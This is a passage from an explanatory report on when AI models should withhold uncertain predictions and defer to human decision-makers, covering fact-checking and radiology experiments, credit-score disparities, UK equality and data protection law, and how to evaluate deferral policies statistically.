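| People decide every statement | One of three average probabilities | 72.5% |
| The model decides the confident cases, people the rest | No predictions | 74.7% |
| The model decides the confident cases, people the rest | The prediction for each statement they decide | 74.9% |

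The last two rows directly test the fourth premise under the automation design. Showing the uncertain predictions raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more, so hiding the predictions could still reduce accuracy slightly. People who didn't see the predictions also got more than a bare notice, since they knew that 57% of the statements in their group were true.

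The policy in the third row comes close to the advice design, though no policy in the experiment matches it exactly. People saw 0.24 when the prediction was below 0.40, 0.57 when it was between 0.40 and 0.68, and 0.81 when it was higher. For the middle group, they learned only that the statement was uncertain and what the group's average was. Their overall accuracy was no lower than that of people who saw the exact predictions.

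Nearly all the benefit of the predictions came from the confident ones. Without predictions, people were right on 61% of the statements in the lowest group, 64% in the middle group and 74% in the highest. With the three averages, they were right on 73% in the lowest group, 64% in the middle group, as the researchers had forecast, and 78% in the highest.

These results give some support to Sargeant and colleagues' claim about predictions near the threshold. On the estimated curve, a person who sees a prediction of 0.69 is right about 69% of the time, while one who knows only the average of 0.57 is right about 64% of the time. The loss from hiding predictions is therefore largest at the edges of the band. The researchers calculated that the best policy that hides predictions has a narrower band, from about 0.40 to 0.67. An organisation that chooses its threshold assuming people will see the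 predictions should probably narrow its band if it hides them.

The experiment also casts doubt on a common reason for hiding uncertain predictions, that people stop thinking once they have seen one. When the model's probability was above 0.75, showing it reduced the time people spent on a statement by 7 seconds, from an average of about 48 seconds without predictions. When the probability was between 0.25 and 0.75, the reduction was 1 second, too small to distinguish from chance. The larger reduction came from confident predictions, which selective abstention still shows.

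### Why the two experiments differ

Overlap between the human's evidence and the model's is a likely reason why uncertain predictions hurt the radiologists but not the fact-checkers. The radiologists and their algorithm read the same image. The fact-checkers could search the web, which their model couldn't, and their unaided judgements correlated only weakly with its predictions (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so they had less shared evidence to count twice.

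The fact-checkers instead trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the model would add only 0.1 points. Withholding the prediction does not correct overconfidence, and it leaves people to rely only on the judgement they overrate.

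The choice matters less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4% of statements right when it could search the web. The best policy still sent 13.9% of statements to people, but most of these were near the edges of the band, where people barely outperformed the model. Involving people at all improved accuracy by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. These estimates are based on how the original participants responded to GPT-4o, since nobody judged statements with the newer model's help.

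In the advice design, the alternative to an aided person is an unaided one, so the relevant comparison is between people's accuracy with predictions and without them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that most studies in a 2024 meta-analysis (by Vaccaro and co-authors) don't find complementarity, meaning a team that outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. That is the wrong test for this design. The fact-checkers who decided every statement were about 3.5 percentage points more accurate with predictions than without them, but they would not count as complementary because their 72.3% was below the model's 73.3%. A study can therefore count against human-AI teams in the meta-analysis and still be evidence against hiding predictions.

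### Warning flags

An organisation can also show uncertain predictions in a way that might prevent misuse. Sargeant and colleagues propose "selective friction", in which the person sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They prefer it to abstention mainly for legal reasons and say its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain.

A flag might prompt an officer to read the file again before accepting a weak prediction. But an officer in a hurry might take the flag to mean that the prediction is worthless and ignore the prediction, which would have the same result as hiding it. The width of the band matters for flags too, because if they appear on a large share of files, the officer may stop noticing them, and the effect would be the same as showing him the uncertain prediction without a flag.

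In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but required five general written warnings with every report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such a tool and the score has already anchored them. Warnings that appear on every report also can't help a judge tell a weak prediction from a strong one, as a selective flag is meant to do.

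Bondi and colleagues' experiment with animal photographs comes closest to testing a flag on uncertain cases. Participants did worse when they saw the model's prediction. Adding a message that the model had deferred partly offset this, but showing the message alone worked better. The model was right on only half of the deferred images, so withholding its predictions lost nothing useful. The result could easily be different in the example of 200 cases, where the model is right on 65%.

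The three-signal policy in the fact-checking experiment is called "Stoplight", but participants saw a probability rather than a colour or a warning, because the researchers wanted to avoid any effect of wording. The experiment therefore shows that people can do well with coarse information, but not how they would respond to a signal such as a yellow flag.

### Showing a calibrated probability

A probability gives the direction and strength of the model's prediction, which a notice leaves out. The fact-checking study is the best test of showing a probability, because it compared people who saw a calibrated one with people who didn't on a group of uncertain cases. It found almost no difference. The radiologists also saw probabilities, for both confident and uncertain cases, and the uncertain ones made their decisions worse.

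Better calibration may not make a probability more useful. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two earlier sets of user studies. In Vodrahalli and co-authors' studies, people tended to do better when the stated confidence was deliberately too high or too low. In Cao and co-authors' studies, people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer a theoretical explanation, also described by Nalisnick and colleagues. If the person has information that the model lacks, the model's probability should be calibrated for each level of the person's confidence as well as on the model's own data. The last row of the earlier table shows why. A model that gives a probability of 0.65 for all 200 cases is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right on 85% of the cases where staff feel sure and 45% of those where they don't. An officer who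 consults it when he is unsure sees "65%", but the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. To give him the correct figure, the system would first need a measure of how sure he was.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Recording the person's own judgement before revealing the prediction would provide that information. It might also make people less likely to adopt the model's answer without thinking, since they would already have formed an opinion.

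Agarwal and colleagues used this order in one part of the radiology experiment, where 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with its predictions. This part provides little direct evidence that asking first improves decisions, because it wasn't limited to uncertain predictions and was designed to measure how radiologists change their minds, not to compare this order with showing the prediction first. The effect of the prediction is also hard to separate from the effect of looking at an X-ray twice, although the researchers found no sign in the other parts of the experiment that practice improved diagnosis.

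The more useful finding comes from combining this group with 33 radiologists who assessed each patient with and without the algorithm, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Predictions helped when the radiologist had been unsure without them, and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that there was no abnormality. Any second reading could produce part of this pattern, because someone whose first answer was very confident has more room to get worse than to get better. But we would also expect it from the example of 200 cases, since a 65% accurate model can improve on a person who is right 60% of the time but not on one who is right 80%.

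So the system could instead ask for the person's answer and confidence, then show the prediction only if the person is unsure. In the example, even staff who follow every prediction they see would make only 55 errors under this rule, because they would never see a prediction in the cases where their own judgement is better. Selective abstention can't achieve this, because its threshold depends only on the model's uncertainty and all 200 predictions are uncertain. Neither experiment tested such a rule, and the rule would fail if the model were right on only 45% of the cases where staff feel unsure.

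The possible gain also varies between tasks. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical formula using both the model's prediction and the fact-checker's stated probability would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested. Asking fact-checkers for their judgement first would therefore add very little. The radiologists had more to gain, since combining their judgement with the algorithm's raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.88.

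People might also change their answers once they know how the system will use them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that someone whose judgement goes into a formula has a reason to exaggerate it. If a system shows predictions only to people who say they are unsure, a loan officer could say he is unsure every time so that he has a recommendation to point to if the loan goes bad.

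## Who is sent to the human track

The bank uses the same threshold for every applicant, but the model may be uncertain about members of some groups more often than others. Under selective abstention, some applicants get a decision made with the model, while others go to a human track, where people decide without it. Groups with many members on the human track are affected most by how well people decide there.

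### Thin files and noisy scores

Credit files are a well-documented example of unequal uncertainty. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million American consumers to estimates of their income, race and ethnicity. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. To get around the selective labels problem, they checked whether applicants, including those refused a mortgage, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card.

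The score's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks applicants by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others. It was 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest.

A scoring model might fit minority applicants badly because it was trained mostly on data from other people, or because the law forbids using race. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from nearly 365,000 applications. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in training changed the gap much. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of it. The rest was mostly among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson attribute this part to differences in which defaults lenders report and in how predictable default is. A more advanced model trained on the same files would therefore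 probably leave most of the gap.

Less information raises a model's average entropy, but it doesn't always put more people in the uncertain band. If an applicant's file contains almost nothing, a calibrated model can only give them a probability near their group's average, which may be outside that band. In the invented examples below, the bank sends everyone with a probability between 0.32 and 0.68 to a human.

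| Group's average chance of repaying | Files | Predictions | Average entropy | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Full | 0.90 for half, 0.40 for half | 0.72 bits | 50% |
| 65% | Thin | 0.65 for everyone | 0.93 bits | 100% |
| 90% | Full | 0.97 for 80%, 0.62 for 20% | 0.35 bits | 20% |
| 90% | Thin | 0.90 for everyone | 0.47 bits | 0% |

Thin files double the share of applicants deferred in the group where 65% repay and reduce it to zero in the group where 90% repay. Blattner and Nelson measured how well the score predicts default, not how many people a lender would defer at a given threshold. Their findings make unequal deferral plausible, but a lender whose applicants nearly all repay would have to check whether it happens.

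Thin files can also hurt applicants when no cases are sent to humans. A bank that lends only to applicants scoring above 0.92 would refuse everyone in the last row, although four fifths of them have a 97% chance of repaying. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups could reduce the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half.

They also point out that unequal access to credit now leads to unequal credit histories later. If officers refuse most applicants with thin files, these applicants won't get the loans that would have built their records, and the model's predictions will be just as uncertain the next time they apply. However, an officer may be particularly useful to these applicants if he learns something that isn't in their files, such as a steady job or a long record of paying rent.

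### Calibration within groups

A model can be well calibrated for all applicants together and still give misleading probabilities for one group. Within-group calibration requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies in every group $g$, at every probability $p$:

$$P(\text{repays} \mid \text{prediction} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

Sargeant and colleagues assume that their model is calibrated for the population but not for each group. In the example below, the bank's model is calibrated overall at both predictions but not within either group.

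| Prediction | Larger group: repaid | Smaller group: repaid | Everyone: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 44 of 80 (55%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 60 of 100 |
| 0.75 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 75 of 100 |

The bank defers all applicants who score 0.60, including 20 from the smaller group whose real chance of repaying is 80%, well outside the uncertain band. It defers nobody who scores 0.75, although the real chance for the smaller group at that score is 55%. Poor calibration can therefore send too many or too few of a group's members to the human track.

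In lending, a model may send too few minority and low-income applicants to human reviewers. Blattner and Nelson found that default rates changed less with the credit score among these consumers than among others. A very high or very low score is therefore weaker evidence about whether they will default, and a model that ignores this can be overconfident about them.

Recalibrating the model for each group would correct the probabilities, but it wouldn't supply missing information. The thin-file group at 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, and the bank still sends all its members to human reviewers.

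### When one group's errors rise

Suppose the bank has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and uses the automation design. It defers a tenth of group A and half of group B.

| Group | Cases deferred | Errors if the model decides | Errors if officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 32 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 35 | 40 |
| Both | 180 | 67 | 60 |

Deferral reduces total errors by 7 but increases group B's errors by 5. A bank that looked only at the total would consider the policy a success. Leaving group B's uncertain cases to the model would avoid those 5 errors and reduce the total to 55.

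Group B is worse off because officers make more errors than the model on the group's deferred cases, not because the bank defers so many. If officers made only 20 errors on those 100 cases, group B would gain more than group A.

The bank might not notice the harm. Suppose the model's 35 errors in group B would be 20 loans to people who default and 15 refusals of people who would have repaid. Cautious officers make 10 bad loans and 30 wrongful refusals. The bank sees few defaults in group B, but its wrongful refusals, which it cannot count directly, have doubled.

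### Abstention and accuracy gaps

Much of the concern about these unequal effects comes from a 2020 paper by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested abstention on five image and text datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may be undiagnosed and untreated.

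On all five datasets, abstention made the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but accuracy rose less, or even fell, for the group where it was lowest. When a model that compared sentences abstained on half of all cases, its accuracy for that group rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to predict hair colour from photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

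Abstaining when unsure can lower a model's accuracy on a group, because a model that relies on a shortcut is often confidently wrong where the shortcut fails. Suppose it gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right, and is confident in 20 of its right answers and 40 of its wrong ones. If it abstains whenever it isn't confident, its accuracy on the cases it still answers is 33% (20 of 60), down from 40%.

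Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a prediction's "margin" as the model's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, or another symmetrical distribution that meets a mild condition, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below.

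Abstention can still reduce the group's total errors, even though the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps has fallen. In the example, the model's mistakes fall from 60 to 40, so the group has fewer errors overall if people get fewer than 20 of the 40 deferred cases wrong. Jones and colleagues studied only the model's accuracy and left the drawbacks of abstention, and differences in how often groups receive a prediction, to later research.

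The groups studied also differ from those in discrimination law. Each is defined by both an attribute and the correct answer, such as patients who have no chest tube but do have fluid around the lung. A group such as women would include patients with and without fluid, so its accuracy gap could be smaller.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss. Accuracy without abstention became similar across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset. The method requires training data that records each person's group, which a lender may not have. It may also do little for people with thin credit files, because the model lacks information about them, and reweighting the groups hardly helped when Blattner and Nelson tried it.

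### Matching deferral to the decision-maker

Learning to defer can avoid sending cases to people who decide them badly. Madras and colleagues tested it on data about defendants and patients, using simulated decision-makers that had information the model lacked. In one test, they made the decision-maker unreliable for younger defendants or male patients by giving each answer about them a 30% chance of being reversed. The system learned to defer fewer of these cases. It was more accurate overall than ordinary abstention and could also be more accurate for the subgroup it served worst.

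In another test, the decision-maker was strongly biased against one group. Madras and colleagues trained the system to reduce both overall errors and differences between the groups' false positive and false negative rates. The system deferred less when the decision-maker was biased and sent the two groups' cases to the decision-maker at different rates, which partly offset the bias.

These results support measuring human accuracy separately for each group before setting a deferral rule. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a real court or bank, because real people's mistakes may be harder to predict than simulated ones. The method also makes errors more equal partly by treating groups unequally at an earlier stage, which may create a legal problem.

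### The argument under the Equality Act

Sargeant and colleagues examine selective abstention under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which covers financial services and public functions such as policing. Their conclusions are a scholarly argument, not a court ruling.

They think direct discrimination is unlikely, though they leave the question open. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and organisations generally can't defend it as justified. A model's uncertainty isn't a close enough substitute for race or sex, because it also depends on data quality and how well the model fits, whereas pregnancy corresponds exactly to sex.

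Indirect discrimination is more plausible. The argument has three steps:

1. **A neutral rule.** The bank withholds the prediction from any applicant whose uncertainty passes the threshold.
2. **A particular disadvantage.** Members of a protected group go to the human track more often, where they may wait longer and depend more on which officer they get.
3. **Proportionality.** The rule is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals.

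The second step is open to challenge. Sargeant and colleagues argue that diversion into a less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage, but a lender could reply that the group benefits because officers make fewer mistakes with its applications. The longer wait is mainly a problem under the automation design, since an officer reads every file under the advice design anyway.

To justify the policy as proportionate, the organisation must show that sending uncertain cases to unaided people reduces wrongful decisions, and that no less discriminatory measure would achieve this. In the two-group example, the fall from 67 errors to 60 wouldn't be enough, because wrongful refusals in group B doubled and letting the model decide group B's uncertain cases would have produced fewer errors.

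Sargeant and colleagues suggest three alternatives to abstention: recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, and showing uncertain predictions with a warning. Recalibration is the least controversial, and they argue that a claimant's case is stronger if the disparity comes from poor calibration that the organisation could have corrected. Separate thresholds are legally risky because a bank that set them by race or sex would be treating applicants differently based on a protected characteristic.

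They prefer flags on legal grounds. With a flag, everyone's case goes through the same process and the officer still has the prediction, so a flag is less restrictive than abstention and more likely to be proportionate.

But Sargeant and colleagues also have serious doubts about flags, beyond the risk that officers misread or ignore them. They worry most that when the model leans towards approval, officers will use its uncertainty as a reason to refuse. If officers do this more often to members of a protected group, flags harm the people they are supposed to protect. Sargeant and colleagues call for research on whether this happens. Abstention carries a similar risk, since an officer who never sees the favourable prediction can refuse the applicant without having to disagree with the model.

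Public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality before they adopt a system. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body that buys a model without asking whether it is calibrated within groups probably breaches the same duty. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.

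### The incentive to add a person

Data protection law gives organisations another reason to involve people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's general ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. An organisation can now automate most such decisions if it tells the people affected about them and lets those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health information.

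These safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that other decisions aren't covered, even when AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation can therefore avoid the safeguards by adding a person, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

Under the automation design, an applicant whom the model refuses can demand human intervention and contest the decision under these rules, but one whom an officer refuses after the model abstains can't, because a person made the decision. If group B's members are on the human track more often, they are less likely to have these rights. They can still bring a discrimination claim, since the Equality Act applies to both tracks.

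Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, updated on 31 March 2026, makes it clearer what counts as meaningful involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". The reviewer should consider the relevant facts, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. A statutory code on the subject was still forthcoming in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

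An unaided officer who studies the file could meet these criteria fairly easily. Under the advice design, they are harder to meet when the model is confident, because the officer sees "low risk" or "high risk" and may simply agree. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such decisions may in substance be automated. The legal test applies whether or not the model is confident, but abstention adds independent judgement only when it is uncertain. In an impact assessment for the draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

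The incentive to involve people is stronger in the European Union, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation still gives people a right, with three exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. An EU lender that automated the decisions its model was confident about would need to meet one of the exceptions, however accurate those decisions were.

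A lender that adds officers to satisfy data protection law may increase its risk under equality law if those officers make more mistakes with some groups than the model did. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. Sargeant and colleagues propose that they also record the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered an abstention or a flag, and why the person agreed or disagreed with the prediction. If a lender can link those records to applicants' protected characteristics, it can at least see which groups its threshold sends to the human track and how often officers refuse them there.

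## Testing a deferral policy as a whole

Testing the four premises one at a time may not show whether a policy reduces errors, because the parts of the policy affect one another. A wider uncertain band, for example, gives officers more cases, which may make them less accurate on each. The most reliable test is to run the whole policy with its real threshold, notice and staff, and compare its errors with those of the alternatives.

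### Joining decisions on paper

Many studies of deferral use a cheaper method. They take the decisions that people and a model made separately on past cases and calculate what the two would have achieved together, without deferring any cases to people.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* combined an AI system's readings of chest X-rays with an emergency physician's separate readings of the same images. Counting an X-ray as abnormal if either reading was abnormal gave a sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities found) of 90.0%, but reduced specificity (the share of normal cases cleared) from 97.0% for the AI alone to 90.0%. Counting it as abnormal only if both readings were abnormal gave a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 99.5%. According to the paper, these results are statistical simulations, and trust, experience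 and automation bias could change how a physician and an AI system perform together.

The main problem with testing deferral on recorded decisions is that people made those decisions while seeing the usual mix of cases and without being told that a model had abstained. Deferral changes both conditions, which could make people more or less accurate.

Testing a policy on past records is still useful for rejecting bad policies and for calculating how much room for error a policy has. In the 1,000-case example, the model errs on 35% of the uncertain cases. If staff erred on 34% of them in those records, a very small effect of the notice could cancel the gain. If they erred on 15%, the policy would still reduce errors even if the notice doubled that rate.

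### What to compare

A sound test measures error rates on the uncertain cases for the model alone, people who don't see its prediction, people who see it, and people who see it with a warning flag. The people who don't see the prediction should get the same notice they would get in practice.

| Compared on the uncertain cases | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The model alone and people told that it abstained | Whether abstention helps under the automation design |
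| People who see the prediction and people told that the model abstained | Whether hiding the prediction helps under the advice design |
| People who see a flagged prediction and people told that the model abstained | Whether a warning would work better than hiding the prediction |

Random assignment makes the groups of cases comparable. The simplest method is to assign each uncertain case at random, but the same officer then sees some uncertain predictions and not others. This may affect how he treats both kinds of case, as it may have done in the experiment with animal photographs. Assigning each officer or branch to a single arrangement avoids this problem but requires more cases.

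Random assignment also partly solves the selective labels problem. For example, a bank could randomly assign 1,000 uncertain applicants to officers who see the predictions and 1,000 to officers who don't.

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who see the predictions | 450 | 150 |
| Officers who don't | 430 | 170 |

The bank doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid. But random assignment gives the two groups about the same number of applicants who would repay, so 20 fewer repaid loans means about 20 more wrongful refusals. Together with the 20 extra defaults, this means hiding the predictions causes about 40 more errors. Random assignment also let the Wisconsin bail trial compare judges with and without the recommendation.

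This method can't measure the model alone unless the model makes some of the decisions. If an officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, nobody finds out which decision was right. The bank would therefore have to let the model decide a random share of the uncertain applications.

### Recording the hidden predictions

Where outcomes are known for every case, the organisation can measure the model alone much more easily, by recording each prediction it hides and later checking whether the prediction was right. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect of deferral on the deferred cases is then people's accuracy on those cases minus the model's.

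Deferral changes accuracy more on the deferred cases than across the whole system, because the system-wide figure also includes the cases the model kept, which deferral doesn't change. A report that gives only one of these figures can make the same policy look impressive or trivial, depending on which one it gives.

Sometimes an organisation can't see the hidden predictions, for example because it bought the model from a company that returns only a notice when the model abstains. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat these abstentions as missing data. They try to estimate what they call the counterfactual score, the average score the model would get if it couldn't abstain. If $S$ is the score of a prediction, whether or not anyone sees it, the counterfactual score is

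$$\psi = E[S]$$

The model's accuracy on the predictions it does reveal is a poor substitute, since it probably abstains where it performs worst. Choe and colleagues prove that the revealed predictions are enough to estimate $\psi$ under two conditions:

1. The test cases are independent of the training data. The decision to abstain then can't depend on the true outcome except through the information the model has about the case.
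2. Every case has at least a small chance of getting a prediction.

A fixed threshold breaks the second condition because the model always abstains inside the band. It could be right on 65% of those cases or on none of them, and the predictions we can see would be the same.

The remedy is to reveal some uncertain predictions at random. If a random 200 of 2,000 uncertain predictions are revealed and 130 are right, the model's estimated accuracy on all 2,000 is 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Choe and colleagues develop more efficient estimates that also use information about each case, and suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy that requires revealing some of these predictions at random.

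Palomba and colleagues consider random abstention impractical for deferral. Their objection is reasonable if random abstention means letting a model decide a doubtful diagnosis by itself. Under the advice design, though, a trial would randomly show some uncertain predictions to officers anyway. An organisation that runs its own model can avoid the problem by recording every prediction.

Measuring only the model also leaves out how well people decide the cases it defers. An old measure described by Choe and colleagues counts an abstention as a success if the model's withheld prediction was wrong. It would give a perfect score to a model that abstains exactly when it would have been wrong, even if the people who receive those cases get them all wrong too.

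### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If nobody has recorded the hidden predictions, Palomba and colleagues suggest a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases that fall just either side of the threshold:

1. Put the cases in order of the score that decides whether to defer them.
2. Fit a line to the accuracy of the model's decisions just below the threshold and another to the accuracy of people's decisions just above it.
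3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. The gap estimates how much more accurate people are than the model on cases at that score.

Suppose the invented bank uses the automation design. At the upper edge of its band, where the predicted probability of repayment is 0.68, the model decides correctly for about 68% of applicants just outside the band, and officers decide correctly for about 74% of those just inside. If we ignore the missing outcomes of refused applicants, deferral improves accuracy there by about 6 percentage points.

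The comparison doesn't measure how deferral affects errors for applicants near 0.50. The model would judge half of them correctly, while officers might judge 65% or only 45% correctly. Deferral would prevent many errors in the first case and add errors in the second, yet the gap at the threshold could be the same in both.

The method also assumes that accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold if the same decision-maker handled both sides. If the bank asks every deferred applicant for six months of bank statements, the gap in accuracy includes the effect of those documents. Palomba and colleagues note that data can sometimes show that this assumption is false but can't prove it true.

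The accuracy gap between people and the model at the threshold is most useful for adjusting that threshold. The organisation should defer slightly more cases if people are more accurate than the model there, and fewer if they are less accurate. On artificial data, Palomba and colleagues found that people were 36 percentage points less accurate than the model at the threshold when coverage was 20%, and 49 points more accurate when it was 60%. The system was most accurate overall when coverage was between 40% and 50%, where the gap wasn't statistically significant.

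On four real datasets, most of the gaps weren't statistically significant either. Palomba and colleagues give two possible reasons. The test sets were small, and people and the model may have been about equally accurate near the threshold.

A hospital that introduces a model into a process run by doctors may need this method even if it records every prediction. From those records, it knows what the model would have done with the deferred patients, but it doesn't know what doctors would have done with the patients whose cases the model now decides. It could find out for the whole range of scores by also sending doctors a random sample of the confident cases.

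Under the advice design, the same method compares officers who see a prediction of 0.69 with officers who get only a notice when the prediction is 0.67. This would measure the effect of hiding predictions at the edge of the band. The fact-checking experiment suggested that the loss from hiding them is largest there, so the comparison may overstate the loss across the whole band.

### How many cases a trial needs

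A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is about

$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. In the 1,000-case example, sending the uncertain cases to staff lowers the error rate on those cases from 35% to 30%, which lowers the overall error rate from 11% to 10%.

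| What the trial randomises | Difference to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Only the uncertain cases | 35% to 30% | about 1,370 |
| All cases | 11% to 10% | about 14,700 |

The confident cases add chance variation but no effect, and including them makes the difference in error rates one-fifth as large. The test then needs nearly 11 times as many cases. The smaller difference alone would require 25 times as many, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, but error rates near 10% vary less by chance than rates near 30%.

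Only a fifth of applications are uncertain, so the bank would need about 13,700 applications to find 2,740 uncertain ones for the smaller trial, compared with about 29,400 for the larger trial. The smaller trial would therefore take about half as long, rather than an eleventh, but the bank would have to check the outcomes of less than a tenth as many cases.

Under the automation design, a trial can safely leave out the confident cases, because the model decides them the same way however the uncertain ones are handled. Under the advice design, officers who see only confident predictions may start to trust those predictions more. A trial limited to the uncertain cases would miss any errors this causes, so a test of the whole policy has to include both kinds of case.

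The bank could need even fewer cases if it recorded the hidden predictions and knew every outcome, because it could then compare the officer and the model on the same deferred cases. If they disagreed on 30% of these cases and the officer was right in 35 of every 60 disagreements, the difference would again be 5 points. About 940 deferred cases would then be enough in total, compared with 2,740 in the randomised trial.

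Other questions need far more cases. If 32% of aided decisions and 30% of unaided decisions are wrong, detecting the difference takes about 8,400 uncertain cases per group. Assigning officers to groups, instead of individual cases, also raises the number, because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. If each officer decides 50 cases and the correlation between an officer's errors is 0.02, the 1,370 cases per group become about 2,700.

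Testing the effect on one group of people is harder still. If the group makes up a fifth of the uncertain cases, a trial needs about five times as many cases to detect the same effect in that group. In chest X-ray data, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by up to 26 percentage points for male patients. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that deferral benefits men but not women, but a nonsignificant gain may still be real, so it would be better to test whether the effects for men and women differ.

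### Where a system's gain comes from

A system that combines people and a model can make fewer errors than people alone without any benefit from abstention. Compared with people deciding everything, its gain comes from the cases the model keeps:

$$k\,(u_K - m_K)$$

where $k$ is coverage, and $u_K$ and $m_K$ are the error rates of people and the model on the kept cases. If past decisions supply the human results, people's decisions on the deferred cases are the same in both totals and cancel out.

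In the 1,000-case example, staff who err on 20% of all cases and 30% of the uncertain ones would make 200 errors working alone, while the combined system would make 100. An evaluator could truthfully report that the system makes half as many errors as staff alone, even though deferring the uncertain cases prevents only 10 of the model's 110 errors.

### Ultrasound scans

*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example of a gain from uncertainty-based referral. The study concerned the classification of ovarian tumours in 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Laboratory examination of tissue gave the correct diagnosis. In total, 66 doctors, half of them experts, had assessed the patients' scans, with about 14 doctors assessing each patient.

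Konuk and colleagues tested seven kinds of model, letting each decide the cases it was confident about and using doctors' existing assessments for the rest. They calculated the combined error rate for every possible share of cases decided by the model. For each kind of model, the best combination did better than either the doctors or the model alone. On scans from types of machine absent from the training data, the combination scored about 4% higher than either on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

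Referring more patients improved the combined results up to a point, then made them worse. The best referral rate varied widely. For patients from the same hospitals as the training data, one model did best when it referred about 5% of them and another when it referred about 40%. At unfamiliar hospitals or with unfamiliar machines, the systems had to refer more patients to perform well.

The gain over the model alone came from abstaining on uncertain cases, but its size is doubtful. The doctors weren't responding to referrals, and Konuk and colleagues reported each system at its best threshold, which makes results look better than they would with a threshold chosen in advance. One of the test sets had only 278 patients, so a 5% referral rate is about 14 people. Konuk and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen on one set of patients may not work at a new hospital.

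They also tested a process in which the model and a less experienced doctor both assess every patient, and an expert decides when they disagree or the model abstains. Its results varied less with the type of model and the threshold. Since this process adds another doctor, who is an expert, its results can't be credited to abstention alone.

### Breast screening

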